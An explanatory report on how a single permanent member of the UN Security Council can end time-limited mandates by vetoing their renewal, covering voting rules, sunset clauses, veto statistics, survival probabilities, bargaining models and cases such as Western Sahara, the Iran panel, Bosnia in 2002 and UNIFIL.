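# The reverse veto: how one permanent member can end UN monitoring by blocking its renewal

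## How Security Council mandates are created, renewed and ended

The United Nations Security Council has fifteen member states and primary responsibility under the UN Charter for international peace and security. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States hold permanent seats. The General Assembly, which includes all 193 UN members, elects the other ten for two-year terms. The Council can make decisions on peace and security that bind every member state, while the Assembly can only make recommendations. When the Council sends peacekeepers, imposes sanctions or appoints investigators, it adopts a resolution that sets out a mandate, meaning a task and the authority to carry it out.

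Many mandates have an end date and lapse unless the Council votes to extend them. Any of the five permanent members can block an extension by voting against it, so a single government can close a monitoring body that the other fourteen members want to keep, without having to win support for closing it.

Security Council Report, an independent organisation that follows the Council's work, found that renewals of peace operations, sanctions regimes and expert panels are most of the resolutions that members negotiate. The Council adopted 50 to 60 resolutions in an average year over the past decade, but the number has dropped to the low 40s since 2024, according to the organisation's *The Security Council and the Power of the Pen* (2026).

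### The voting rule

Article 27(3) of the Charter requires, for any decision that is not procedural, "an affirmative vote of nine members including the concurring votes of the permanent members". Read literally, this means all five permanent members must vote yes, but the Council dropped that reading almost at once. On 29 April 1946 the Soviet Union abstained on a resolution about Franco's Spain, and the Council treated the resolution as adopted. The Soviet delegate said this should set no precedent, but according to Security Council Report's *The Veto* (2015), abstentions have counted as concurring votes ever since.

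So a draft has to pass two tests. At least nine of the fifteen members must vote for it, and no permanent member may vote against it. A permanent member that abstains does not block the draft, though it does not help it to nine votes either. A veto, strictly, is a permanent member's negative vote on a draft that otherwise has its nine. Any seven members can also defeat a draft by abstaining or voting no, and in that case nobody has vetoed anything. (The Charter also obliges a party to a dispute to abstain on certain votes, a duty that members now rarely observe.)

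In 2026 the Security Council twice failed to renew the mandate of MINURSO, the UN mission in Western Sahara, once because of a veto and once for lack of votes. The mission had monitored a ceasefire between Morocco and the Polisario Front, the territory's independence movement, since 1991. In October 2025 the Council renewed its mandate for a year by 11 votes to none, with China, Pakistan and Russia abstaining and Algeria not taking part (United Nations, 2025). On 30 October 2026 a new American draft also won 11 votes, but Russia vetoed it. Russia then proposed a plain one-year extension, which got three votes in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, according to Xinhua's *Security Council fails to renew mandate of UN mission for Western Sahara* (2026). The United States cast the vote against, which was not a veto because the draft was already six votes short of the nine it needed.

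Neither text passed, so the mandate expired. Secretary-General António Guterres said the mission would enter its "liquidation phase" on 1 November, according to *UN peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara ends after 35 years* (2026).

In 2025, an American draft resolution on Western Sahara received eleven votes in favour and renewed the peacekeeping mission for a year. A second American draft also received eleven votes in 2026, but it failed. The second draft was considerably different, as it would have ended the peacekeeping mission on 30 April 2027 and replaced it with a political mission, according to the Associated Press report *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated* (Boston 25 News, 2026). Under the voting rule, however, it failed because Russia voted no instead of abstaining as it had in 2025.

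Newspapers often use the word "veto" loosely. Dawn, a Pakistani daily, reported in 2026 that the United States had vetoed a Russian draft on the Middle East. That draft received four votes in favour and would have failed even if the United States had abstained.

The original argument for the veto applies poorly to renewals. At the San Francisco conference of 1945, as Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) recounts, the great powers argued that they could not be expected to take on a duty to act because of a decision they had not agreed to. That argument concerns new obligations, but a member that vetoes a renewal has usually agreed to the mandate before, or at least let it through, and is now withdrawing its consent. The member can correctly reply that it only ever consented to one year. The veto rule is unlikely to change, because amending the Charter requires ratification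 by two-thirds of UN members, including all five that hold the veto.

### The three layers of a sanctions regime

The Security Council builds a sanctions regime, such as the one on Iran, in layers, and a vote on one layer need not affect the others.

The measures in a sanctions regime, such as arms embargoes, asset freezes and travel bans, bind all states. A sanctions committee of all fifteen Council members oversees the regime and decides by consensus. There is usually also a Panel of Experts, a small team of investigators whom the Secretary-General appoints and who report to the committee on violations.

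The Council can set separate end dates for the sanctions measures, the panel and the committee. It can leave the measures open-ended and give the panel one year, or it can set an end date for both. It has done the second with the sanctions against Al-Shabaab, the Somali armed group, so both the measures and the panel needed an extension in 2025. In principle it could also set an end date for the committee, although a committee normally lasts as long as there are measures to oversee.

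The case of Iran shows that sanctions and the committee overseeing them can remain in place when the panel monitoring them is not renewed. In September 2025, a procedure known as snapback restored UN sanctions that the Council had lifted under the 2015 nuclear deal. It also restored the committee and provided for a panel, according to The Times of Israel's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026). On 17 September 2026, the United States asked the Council to extend the panel for another year. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, but Russia and China vetoed the proposal.

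That vote concerned only the panel. The British ambassador said afterwards that the sanctions remained "fully in force", according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). On that view, every state was still bound by them, but Russia and China do not accept that any sanctions came back. The committee could not work because it had no chair, as Council members had not agreed on who would lead their various committees in 2026. The panel formally existed but was not operating when Russia and China vetoed its extension, because the two had rejected eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat proposed in April.

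### A renewal from start to finish

Some weeks before a mandate's end date, the penholder, the Council member that drafts and negotiates resolutions on the subject, starts work on a text. France, the United Kingdom and the United States hold the pen on most subjects, by custom rather than by right. The SCProcedure page *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, on the website that updates a standard handbook of Council procedure, cites a Council note that any member may be a penholder. It also cites rule 32 of the rules of procedure, which gives drafts on the same matter precedence in the order they were submitted. These rules made it possible for two rival texts on Western Sahara to come to a vote on the same day.

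A diligent penholder first consults the other permanent members and, on African questions, the three African members. It also consults the host government, the countries that supply troops and police, and the UN Secretariat. Then it emails a "zero draft" to all fifteen members. Their diplomats read the draft through together and later argue over it line by line, usually away from UN premises, according to a public guide from UN Geneva (2024). The vote usually comes two to three weeks after the zero draft, according to Security Council Report.

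Once the penholder thinks the text is close to agreement, it starts a silence procedure. It circulates the revised draft with a deadline and treats the text as agreed if nobody objects by then. Under the Council's working-methods note, any member may ask for more time or object, which is called "breaking silence". An objection does not defeat the draft, which only the vote can do, but the penholder then goes back to the objector to look for a compromise.

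The penholder then has the final version put "in blue", named after the blue print used for drafts ready for a vote. The vote usually follows within 24 hours. The process can run very close to the deadline. On 31 October 2025, the day MINURSO's previous term expired, Security Council Report's *Western Sahara* (2025) reported that the draft was in blue and that members expected a vote that afternoon.

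If the draft passes, the mandate continues on the terms the new resolution sets. If it fails, and no other draft passes before the end date, the mandate lapses. When members need more time, they can adopt a technical rollover, a short extension on unchanged terms. In March 2026 they used one to extend the mandate of the UN mission in Afghanistan by three months. A rollover is also a resolution, so it needs nine votes in favour and no permanent member voting against it. A permanent member set on ending a mandate can therefore veto the rollover too.

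Under a rule the General Assembly adopted in April 2022, it must meet within ten working days of any Security Council veto, unless it is already holding an emergency special session on the same situation. Vetoing states do not have to explain themselves at the meeting, but up to the end of 2025 all of them chose to speak. The Assembly can criticise, make recommendations and set up its own bodies, but it cannot restore the Council's mandate.

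Most renewals pass without such conflict. One example is the UN force that has monitored the ceasefire between Israel and Syria since 1974. When its mandate came up for renewal in June 2011, the United States and Russia circulated competing drafts and then merged them. After that, they drafted the renewals jointly throughout Syria's civil war, in which they backed opposite sides.

### The default

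What a negative vote does depends on what happens if the Council decides nothing. Call that the default. An invented case makes it plain.

Suppose the Council sends fifty observers to a disputed border. The resolution could end their mandate on 31 December unless the Council renews it, or let the mandate continue until the Council votes to end it. Suppose also that one permanent member, P, disagrees with the other fourteen members about whether the observers should stay, and that each side proposes any resolution it needs to get its way.

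| | Fourteen members want the observers to stay; P wants them out | Fourteen members want the observers out; P wants them to stay |
|---|---|---|
| **Mandate ends on 31 December unless renewed** | P vetoes the renewal. The observers leave. | P's draft renewal gets one vote. The observers leave. |
| **Mandate continues until the Council ends it** | P's draft to end the mission gets one vote. The observers stay. | P vetoes the draft to end the mission. The observers stay. |

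P casts a veto in the top left and bottom right cells. Each time the vote is one against and fourteen in favour, but the veto ends the mission in the first case and preserves it in the second. The observers always leave in the top row and always stay in the bottom row, whatever the fourteen want. When a permanent member and the rest of the Council disagree, the outcome is therefore the default the Council chose when it wrote the resolution.

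In this report, "reverse veto" means a permanent member's vote against renewing a time-limited mandate, which causes the mandate to lapse (top left). Older legal writing, including the scholar David Caron's argument for fixed terms, uses the phrase for the opposite case, in which a veto keeps an open-ended measure in force against the wishes of most members (bottom right).

A default outcome can also take effect without a veto. Under the snapback procedure, sanctions on Iran would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. In September 2025 members voted on two drafts that would have kept them lifted, at least temporarily. Each got four votes in favour and nine against, with two abstentions, according to SCProcedure's *Multiple draft resolutions put to a vote on the same immediate issue* (2025). Both drafts failed because they were five votes short of the nine needed, not because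 a permanent member vetoed them.

### How often the permanent members use the veto

Security Council Report counts 320 vetoes on 264 drafts and amendments between the founding of the UN and the end of 2025. The Soviet Union and then Russia cast 155 of them, the United States 94, the United Kingdom 30, China 21 and France 18. The other two were cast in private meetings in 1953 and 1996 on the choice of a Secretary-General, and according to SCProcedure, the official communiqués did not identify who cast them.

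SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), dated 7 April, also gives a total of 320 vetoes, but on 265 proposals. That total excludes the two unattributed vetoes and includes two new ones, which China and Russia cast on a draft about shipping in the Strait of Hormuz. By Security Council Report's counting method, and with the vetoes on the Iran panel and Western Sahara added, the total at the end of October 2026 is at least 325 vetoes on 267 proposals.

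Vetoes have become more frequent. Permanent members cast 47 vetoes on 37 drafts between 2015 and 2024, compared with 36 on 30 drafts in the previous twenty-five years. France and the United Kingdom have cast none since December 1989, so all the recent vetoes come from Russia, the United States and China. China cast all fifteen of its vetoes between 2007 and the end of 2025 jointly with Russia.

None of these totals separates vetoed renewals from other vetoes. SCProcedure lists vetoes by date, subject, member and vote, and the *Security Council* veto list from the UN's Dag Hammarskjöld Library gives the date, draft, agenda item and member. Counting the mandates that ended this way therefore requires going through the drafts. The four vetoes of 2025 ended no mandate; two blocked drafts on Gaza and two blocked amendments to a resolution on Ukraine. In 2026 the Hormuz draft was a new proposal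 and the Iran draft was a renewal. The American text on Western Sahara is harder to classify because it would have kept the peacekeepers for six months and then abolished their mission.

The totals also miss what diplomats call the pocket veto, a veto threat that keeps a draft from reaching a vote or heavily changes it beforehand. Security Council Report warns that such threats are very difficult to document, because a draft usually enters the written record only when its sponsors expect it to pass. With a renewal, the only visible sign may be a shorter term or a reduced mandate in the adopted resolution.

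## Choosing between a fixed term and an open-ended mandate

Security Council members began putting end dates on sanctions largely because of their experience with Iraq. In August 1990, after Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council imposed a near-total trade embargo, and it kept most of the embargo in place after the 1991 war. The embargo had no end date, so lifting it required a new resolution, which any permanent member could veto.

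The conditions for lifting the embargo were also vague. According to *Security Council Conflicts over Sanctions* (1995), by the Middle East research group MERIP, each permanent member could decide for itself what the resolutions required of Iraq, and the embargo would stay until all five were satisfied. The five disagreed more sharply after late 1993, when Iraq abandoned talks about limited oil sales and pressed for the embargo to be lifted entirely. The law professor Galbraith notes in *Ending Security Council Resolutions* (2015) that the United States used its veto power to prevent any easing.

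The Council lifted the embargo in May 2003, after almost thirteen years. The United States, which had previously blocked its easing, supported the proposal to lift it after leading the invasion of Iraq. PBS (2003) reported that fourteen members voted in favour and Syria was absent. UN inspectors had not yet certified that Iraq was free of banned weapons.

### Caron's objection and his remedy

David Caron objected to this blocking power, the older sense of "reverse veto", in a 1993 article on the legitimacy of the Council's collective authority. The power is a problem for legitimacy because one government could hold every UN member to a measure that the other fourteen Council members had come to regret.

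According to Galbraith, Caron concluded that old resolutions do not simply expire. He proposed writing a special voting rule into the resolution, so that a large majority of the Council could end the measure and no permanent member could block it. If a sanctions resolution set that majority at twelve votes, for example, no permanent member could keep or end the sanctions alone.

A sunset clause moves the blocking power from the member that wants to keep a measure to the member that wants to end it. The Council nevertheless preferred sunset clauses. Galbraith found that until 2015 its resolutions almost always had either an end date or no termination terms at all. The snapback procedure for Iran, which allowed a single state to start a termination, was an exception. One likely reason for the preference is that a sunset clause leaves every permanent member with its veto, whereas Caron's rule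 would have required all five to give up their vetoes over when a measure ends.

### How end dates spread

The shift to time limits came around 2000. In *A Decade of Sanctions against Iraq*, Oette (2002) observed that the Council had recently stopped imposing sanctions without time limits. In May 2000 the Council limited its arms embargo on Eritrea and Ethiopia to twelve months, and in March 2001 it limited new sanctions against Liberia to one year. In the Liberia resolution, the Council also indicated that it would consider Liberia's compliance when deciding whether to extend them.

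Boon's *Terminating Security Council Sanctions* (2014) dates the practice earlier, listing twelve-month clauses in 1993 resolutions on Haiti and Libya and a 1998 resolution on Angola. It classes the Eritrea and Ethiopia measures as indefinite. The entries for Libya and for Eritrea and Ethiopia are doubtful, because the Libya sanctions stayed in force for years without annual renewals, and paragraph 16 of the Eritrea and Ethiopia resolution contains a twelve-month limit.

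Council members tried to agree on a general rule for how long sanctions should last and how they should end. In 2001 the chairman of their working group on sanctions proposed that all sanctions should run for limited periods, with clear conditions for lifting them. The United States and the United Kingdom feared that time limits would weaken their leverage, because a target might expect to get away with meeting only some of the demands. China, France and Russia replied that the Council could always extend the sanctions if the target failed to comply. In December 2003, after more than two years of talks, the group's new chairman reported that members still could not agree on either question.

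The reply from China, France and Russia was correct only as long as no permanent member vetoed an extension. Twenty years later, Russia vetoed an extension of the sanctions on Mali, and they ended.

Even without a rule, twelve months became the commonest term, according to Boon. The pattern varied by subject. Sanctions meant to manage a conflict or protect civilians usually had an end date, while those against terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons usually had none. (Russia later asked for a time limit on the North Korea sanctions, which belong to the second group.)

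Some resolutions contain a promise of review instead, which drafters can easily confuse with a sunset clause. In its 2011 resolution imposing sanctions on Libya, the Council promised to keep the measures under review. In its 2005 resolution on Sudan, it said it was ready to consider changing or ending the measures after twelve months. Neither promise ends the measures automatically, so they continue if members review them and cannot agree.

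The Council has set fixed terms for some open-ended measures long after creating them. In March 2023 it added what Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2023) called a potential sunset clause to the sanctions on Darfur, in western Sudan, with a decision due by September 2024. Security Council Report saw this and the end of the Mali sanctions regime as a sign that several members were growing uneasy with UN sanctions or the bodies that run them.

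### What a fixed term achieves

The legal argument for fixed terms starts from proportionality. Sanctions oblige every state to change how it deals with the target, and they can hurt innocent neighbours and trading partners. Boon argues that they should therefore be temporary and last only as long as the threat does. She suggests asking whether twelve months should be the normal term, so that anyone who wants indefinite sanctions has to justify them.

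This argument is much stronger for sanctions than for monitoring. A trade embargo that outlives its purpose keeps doing damage, while an unneeded Panel of Experts costs money and annoys the governments it writes about but doesn't freeze anyone's assets. If the Council applied the argument consistently, it would give sanctions short terms and monitors long ones. It did the reverse with North Korea, where the sanctions had no end date and the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year.

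A fixed term can also help get a mandate adopted. Galbraith argues that a permanent member with doubts about a proposal is more likely to let it through if it knows it can block renewal later. This may be the best reason to accept an end date, because an open-ended draft that one permanent member vetoes produces no monitoring. But it applies only when a permanent member would not accept the mandate without an end date. If all five would have accepted an open-ended text, the drafter has let any one of them end the monitoring later and gained nothing in return.

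Regular renewals do not always end measures that are no longer needed, although supporters also expect this of them. In 2003 the Council imposed new sanctions on Liberia to support a peace agreement, and most observers thought they had worked. From 2008 onwards the Council repeatedly noted Liberia's significant progress, but in December 2013 it still renewed the sanctions for another year, with a smaller mandate for the panel. Members have to vote when a measure comes up for renewal, but they can vote yes out of habit, and a state with a stake in the measure can usually find unfinished business to justify another year.

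A fixed expiry date gives members a regular chance to change the terms. When the Council renewed the sanctions on the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 2009, for example, it provided for a review within a year that would take account of army and police reform. The Council can hold the same review under an open-ended mandate, but the members who want changes have less bargaining power.

### What each renewal costs

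Opponents of time limits feared from the start that every renewal would face the threat of a veto, according to Joanna Weschler, a Council specialist whom Boon cites. Boon adds that getting a new subject onto the Council's agenda is hard, so a member that cares about a measure would rather keep an existing mandate running than risk losing control of the matter.

Replacing a lapsed sanctions regime has also become harder. The Council created eleven new regimes in the 1990s but only four in the decade before Crisis Group published *Political Divides Drive a Reassessment of UN Sanctions*, which attributes much of the slowdown to rivalry among the permanent members. If a veto causes a regime to lapse, its supporters can create a new one only with the consent of the member that cast the veto.

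Another argument is that pressure works better without a time limit. Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001), in *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions*, examined fourteen cases and judged sanctions at least partly effective in five, including Iraq, which made significant concessions in 1993 and 1994 and could not substantially rebuild its military. The Iraq case shows that open-ended sanctions can produce results, but not that the lack of an end date produced them. Iraq might have made the same concessions under sanctions that the Council renewed each year.

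Suppose that each renewal of a monitoring mandate fails with probability *p*, regardless of earlier outcomes. The mandate then survives *n* renewals with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With one-year terms, it needs fourteen renewals to last fifteen years. If *p* is 5%, its chance of lasting that long is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. With five-year terms, it needs only two renewals, and the chance rises to about 90%.

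| Length of each term | Renewals needed to last 15 years | Survival at 2% risk per renewal | Survival at 5% | Survival at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 29 | 56% | 23% | 5% |
| One year | 14 | 75% | 49% | 23% |
| Three years | 4 | 92% | 81% | 66% |
| Five years | 2 | 96% | 90% | 81% |

An open-ended mandate needs no renewals, so none of these risks apply to it.

A mandate with a 5% risk of being blocked at each annual renewal has about an even chance of ending within fifteen years, although a diplomat who handles only one renewal will almost always succeed.

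### How often vetoes have ended mandates

Whether 5% is realistic depends on how often permanent members have vetoed renewals. The United Nations library's veto list, the UK government's *Vetoed Draft Resolutions in the United Nations Security Council* (2015) and SCProcedure's *Vetoes of draft resolutions and proposed amendments* (2025) all go back to 1946. Of the drafts vetoed since 1990, fifteen would have extended an existing mandate, across nine different mandates.

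| Year of veto | Mandate | Vetoed by | Drafts vetoed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Peacekeepers in Macedonia | China | 1 | Ended |
| 2002 | UN mission in Bosnia | United States | 1 | Renewed soon afterwards |
| 2009 | Observers in Georgia | Russia | 1 | Ended |
| 2017 | Investigation of chemical attacks in Syria | Russia | 3 | Ended |
| 2019–2023 | Cross-border aid to Syria | Russia, joined by China on three drafts | 5 | Renewed on narrower terms in 2020 and 2022, ended in 2023 |
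| 2023 | Sanctions and panel on Mali | Russia | 1 | Ended |
| 2024 | Panel on North Korea | Russia | 1 | Ended |
| 2026 | Panel on Iran | China and Russia | 1 | Ended |
| 2026 | Peacekeepers in Western Sahara | Russia | 1 | Ended |

The list depends on some judgement calls. It includes the American draft on Western Sahara as a renewal, but leaves out a draft on paying for the peacekeepers in Cyprus, which Russia vetoed in 1993, because it dealt with funding rather than the length of the mandate. Different choices would change the total by a few drafts.

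The number of renewals that passed is harder to establish. The Council numbers its resolutions in sequence and adopted more than 2,100 from 1990 through 2025. If half of them renewed something, over 1,000 renewals passed, compared with thirteen vetoed drafts and six mandates ended in the same period. A veto would then have ended a mandate about once for every 180 renewals. The one-half share is a guess, and it is particularly uncertain for the 1990s, when the Council was creating many new missions.

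The record of the last decade looks worse. The Council adopted 50 to 60 resolutions a year between 2016 and 2025, or 500 to 600 in total. Renewals are most of what members negotiate, so a cautious estimate is that 250 to 300 of these resolutions were renewals. In the same period, permanent members vetoed ten renewal drafts and ended four mandates. The risk of losing a mandate was therefore about 1.5% per renewal, and somewhat less if renewals made up well over half of all resolutions. At 1.5%, a mandate has about an 81% chance of surviving fourteen renewals.

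Two more mandates ended this way in 2026, when the Council was adopting only forty-odd resolutions a year. If about half of those were renewals, the rate of such endings that year would be about 9%, though two cases are too few to establish a trend.

All these rates exclude pocket vetoes and missions that closed because the host government wanted them gone. The count of renewals is also too low, because a single resolution sometimes renews both sanctions and a panel.

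### Why the risk is not the same every time

Some renewals carry more risk of a veto than others, although the survival formula assumes the same risk for all. Eight of the fifteen vetoed drafts concerned two mandates, both on Syria, and Russia vetoed thirteen of the fifteen. Vetoes distributed at random across a thousand renewals would not be this concentrated.

Most mandates face almost no risk of a veto in most years, because no permanent member strongly objects to them. The risk rises most clearly when a permanent member becomes a subject of the monitoring. The North Korea panel was renewed annually fourteen times, from 2010 to 2023. Russia vetoed the fifteenth renewal while the panel was looking into reports that Russia was buying North Korean weapons. The earlier renewals made the mandate look safer than it was, because they came from years when the panel had much less to report about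 Russia.

A mandate with a 1.5% risk of ending at each of fourteen renewals has an 81% chance of surviving them all. If a permanent member has become a subject of the investigation by one of those renewals, and the risk at that vote is 60% (an invented figure), the chance falls to about 33%. Nearly all the danger then comes from a single vote, and the drafter can't know in advance which one it will be.

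A permanent member can also veto a renewal for reasons that have little to do with the mandate. China vetoed the renewal of the mission in Macedonia after Macedonia recognised Taiwan, and the United States vetoed the renewal of the mission in Bosnia because of a dispute over the International Criminal Court. Good relations between the monitors and the permanent members would not have prevented either veto.

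This changes the case for longer terms, because their value depends on how long the opposition lasts. If a permanent member is hostile for only a few months, a five-year term will probably outlast the dispute without a vote, and the 90% in the table is about right. But suppose that each year there is a 5% chance of a permanent member turning against the mandate for good. With one-year terms, the mandate lasts fifteen years only if no permanent member turns against it in the first fourteen, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁴, or about 49%. With five-year terms, the last renewal comes at the end of year ten, so the probability rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%.

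Longer terms thus help much less against lasting opposition than the simple formula suggests. In this example, they would still keep the monitors working for about two years longer, on average, after a permanent member had turned against them. Under an open-ended mandate, the hostile member would need eight other votes to end the monitoring, and any of the other four permanent members could veto the attempt.

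## Negotiating a renewal when one member threatens to veto it

A permanent member that is willing to let a mandate lapse can demand changes in exchange for letting the renewal pass, and it can demand more the less it minds a lapse.

### A simple bargaining model

We again consider the permanent member P and treat the other fourteen members as one negotiator that wants the mandate to continue. P demands changes such as a shorter term and fewer tasks. The values below are invented, and only comparisons within a column matter.

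| Outcome | Value to the fourteen | Value to P |
|---|---|---|
| Renewal on unchanged terms | 100 | 10 |
| Renewal that meets half of P's demands | 60 | 35 |
| Renewal that meets all of P's demands | 20 | 60 |
| Lapse | 0 | 30 |

P prefers a lapse (30) to an unchanged renewal (10), so it will veto an unchanged text. If the values change evenly between the rows, a renewal that meets 40% of P's demands is as good for P as a lapse, because 10 + 50 × 0.4 = 30. The fourteen prefer even the weakest renewal to a lapse, so the possible deals range from meeting 40% of P's demands to meeting all of them.

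The deal's place in that range depends largely on who makes the last offer. If the penholder puts a final text to the vote an hour before the mandate expires, P must choose between that text and a lapse, so slightly more than 40% is enough to avoid a veto. If P makes the last offer, the fourteen are better off accepting all its demands than letting the mandate end.

If the mandate were open-ended and everyone's preferences were the same, the permanent member threatening the veto (P) would get nothing, because the other fourteen Council members would have no reason to accept less than the unchanged mandate. P gets at least 40% of its demands solely because the mandate has an end date.

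The fourteen can improve their position by finding another way to do the monitoring. If they had a substitute worth 40 to them, they would meet at most 75% of P's demands. But if the substitute were worth 70, they would stop at 37.5%, which is less than P's minimum, and the mandate would lapse. It would also lapse if P valued a lapse at more than 60, because P would then prefer no mandate even to a renewal that met all its demands.

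### Credible threats and bluffs

A veto threat is credible if P will still prefer a lapse to the proposed text when the vote comes. Suppose P's own troops depend on the mission, so that a lapse is worth 0 to P instead of 30. P would then prefer the unchanged renewal, so its threat would be a bluff. The penholder could call the bluff by putting the unchanged text to a vote.

The other fourteen members seldom know whether P's threat is serious or a bluff. If they meet 40% of P's demands, they get a renewal worth 68 to them. If they insist on the unchanged text, they get 100 if P is bluffing and 0 if it is serious. If *q* is the probability that P is serious, insisting is worth 100 × (1 − *q*) on average, which is more than 68 only if *q* is below 32%. They should therefore give way even to some threats they think are probably bluffs.

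The threatening member's behaviour gives the other Council members some evidence of what it wants. A member that agrees to a technical rollover probably wants concessions more than it wants the mandate to end. A member may also carry out a threat, even if doing so harms its own interests, so that others believe its next one.

### Tactics and responses

Delay puts pressure on the side that fears a lapse more. P can ask for more time or break silence late, until the others have only hours to choose between accepting P's terms and letting the mandate lapse. The penholder's best response is to hold the vote early, because a veto two weeks before the mandate expires leaves time for a second text.

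A technical rollover also relieves that pressure, so P may refuse one. The penholder can prepare for a refusal by writing a wind-down period into the mandate, so that staff still have legal authority to be present the day after it lapses. A wind-down period makes a lapse less damaging for the other fourteen members, but it also makes P's threat more credible if P was worried about a chaotic exit.

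A shorter term lets P make demands more often, twice a year if the term is six months. The other fourteen members may therefore do better to give up a few tasks in return for a longer term.

Cuts to a mandate's tasks can add up, because each negotiation usually starts from the last text. The mandate for cross-border aid to Syria shrank this way over several renewals. If every renewal removed a fifth of the remaining tasks, only 41% would be left after four renewals. The other fourteen Council members can decide in advance the minimum they will accept, but this only helps if they are prepared to let the mandate lapse when the member threatening the veto offers less.

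P can also propose a rival draft, as Russia did over Mali in 2023. Even if the draft has no chance of winning nine votes, it lets P say that it offered a renewal and the others refused. If no other text can pass before the deadline, the other fourteen members should vote for P's draft whenever they prefer it to a lapse. Another permanent member may still block it, as the United States would have done with Russia's 2026 draft on Western Sahara if it had won nine votes.

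### Bosnia and the International Criminal Court

In June 2002 the United States vetoed the renewal of the UN mission in Bosnia, which had about 1,500 members and trained local police. The American government wanted immunity from the International Criminal Court for peacekeepers from countries outside the court, a concession that had little to do with Bosnia. The court, which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, was to come into being on 1 July. The United States had not joined it, but the court could still try Americans for crimes committed on the territory of a member state, such as Bosnia.

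The mandate was due to expire on 21 June, but the Council extended it to 30 June, according to Crimes of War (2002). On that day, according to the United Nations, thirteen members voted to renew the mandate until the end of the year, Bulgaria abstained and the United States vetoed the draft resolution. The draft would also have renewed the authority of the NATO-led force in Bosnia.

RFE/RL (2002) reported that the mission would have ended at midnight, but immediately after the veto the Council extended it by three days. Dawn reported that Britain and France had proposed the extension. On 3 July, hours before the new deadline, members voted unanimously to extend the mission again, to 15 July, according to DW's *UN Bosnia Mission Mandate Extended* (2002).

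Britain and France argued that the court had ample safeguards against politically motivated cases (Schmemann 2002, *US Vetoes Bosnia Mission*). The British ambassador, Jeremy Greenstock, suggested that if Britain was confident its peacekeepers would never appear before the court, the United States had even less to fear. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, replied that a country with global responsibilities would be "a special target" (Los Angeles Times, *Dispute May End U.N. Role in Bosnia*).

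The threat was credible because losing this mission would have done the United States little harm. The European Union was due to take over the police training in January 2003, so a lapse would have ended the UN's work only about six months early. The other members had more at stake, because American officials said they would also oppose renewing other UN-authorised peacekeeping missions. But the United States agreed to three short extensions, which showed that it wanted immunity more than it wanted to close the mission.

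At a public Council meeting on the dispute on 10 July, most of the 39 speakers were worried about the Bosnia mission and UN peacekeeping in general, according to the United Nations' *Bosnia Mission Mandate in Question* (2002). Two days later the Council unanimously adopted a compromise, resolution 1422. It relied on Article 16 of the court's statute, which lets the Council ask the court to defer a case for twelve months at a time. The Council asked that, for a year from 1 July, the court not pursue personnel from states that had not joined it over their conduct in UN-established or UN-authorised operations, unless the Council decided otherwise. The same day, the Council renewed the Bosnia mission until the end of 2002.

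The concession the United States had won also had an end date. The Council had said it intended to renew the deferral every July for as long as necessary, but each renewal needed nine votes. In June 2003 the renewal got twelve, with France, Germany and Syria abstaining. In June 2004 the United States proposed another year, shortly after photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq had become public. Secretary-General Kofi Annan urged members not to agree. The United States could not find nine votes and withdrew its draft, and the deferral lapsed at the end of the month.

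The United States could not use its veto to get a resolution adopted. It could have threatened peacekeeping renewals again, but it was seeking UN help with elections in Iraq and probably had more to lose from a new confrontation. It already had more durable protection for its personnel in one mission. The August 2003 resolution authorising a force for Liberia gave countries outside the International Criminal Court exclusive jurisdiction over their own personnel there, with no end date.

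### The final term for UNIFIL

The UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL) has operated in southern Lebanon since 1978. After the 2006 war between Israel and Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement backed by Iran, the Council expanded the force's task in resolution 1701. UNIFIL monitors the Blue Line, which serves as the boundary between Israel and Lebanon, and supports the Lebanese army in the south.

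UNIFIL's mandate was due to expire on 31 August 2025. The United States initially wanted the force closed in six months, according to Euronews' *ООН проголосовала за прекращение деятельности своих миротворческих сил в Ливане* (2025). No other Council member wanted to end the mission when the talks began. Security Council Report's *UN Interim Force in Lebanon (UNIFIL)* (2025) traces how the text changed after France, the penholder, circulated its first draft.

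| Text | End of the mandate | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| French zero draft, 15 August | 31 August 2026 | Only once the government controlled all of Lebanon and the parties had a political agreement |
| American counter-demand | 31 August 2026, for the last time | Complete by the same day |
| First revised draft, 21 August | The Council would still work towards withdrawal under the same conditions | A review would aim for a start by 31 August 2026 |
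| Resolution 2790, adopted 28 August | 31 December 2026, for the last time | Complete within one year after that |

The United States argued that the Lebanese army was ready to take over. President Trump had also accused UNIFIL of failing "to contain Hezbollah", although the UN's peacekeeping chief, Jean-Pierre Lacroix, pointed out that the Council had never tasked it with disarming the group. Other members thought that closing the mission within a year was premature, because the mission would have to start packing up soon after the renewal. The United States objected to the first revised draft during the silence procedure, but the next version cleared the procedure without objection on 27 August. The Council adopted it unanimously the following day, three days before the mandate expired.

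France got four more months of operations than it had asked for in its first draft, and peacekeepers could stay up to sixteen months longer than the American demand would have allowed. The United States could have vetoed the next renewal anyway, which limited what it gained from the words "for a final time". But the Council had now decided on the closure, so a member that wanted to keep the force would have to reopen that decision.

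This mattered when war broke out again in March 2026 and Israeli forces occupied large parts of southern Lebanon. In June, Secretary-General Guterres gave the Council three options for a smaller presence of 900, 1,500 or 3,000 troops, according to Defense News' *UNIFIL's final months* (2026). A UNIFIL spokesperson told Yeni Şafak that the withdrawal would go ahead if the Council took no decision (*UN Council to decide UNIFIL future as 2026 mandate ends*, 2026).

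In late November the United States still opposed renewing the mandate, according to Arab News' *6 weeks before UNIFIL exits Lebanon, Security Council backs mission*. Lebanon wanted the force to keep its current tasks for the first six months of 2027, which would require amending resolution 2790.

France instead drafted a resolution that kept the end date but gave the peacekeepers extra tasks during their withdrawal, including help with mine clearance and monitoring of the ceasefire, according to an unofficial translation in Lebanon 24's *النص الحرفي للمسودة الفرنسية للقرار الدولي بشأن لبنان* (2026). Under resolution 2790 alone, their tasks were mostly to protect and support UN personnel, with a limited role in protecting civilians and aid deliveries.

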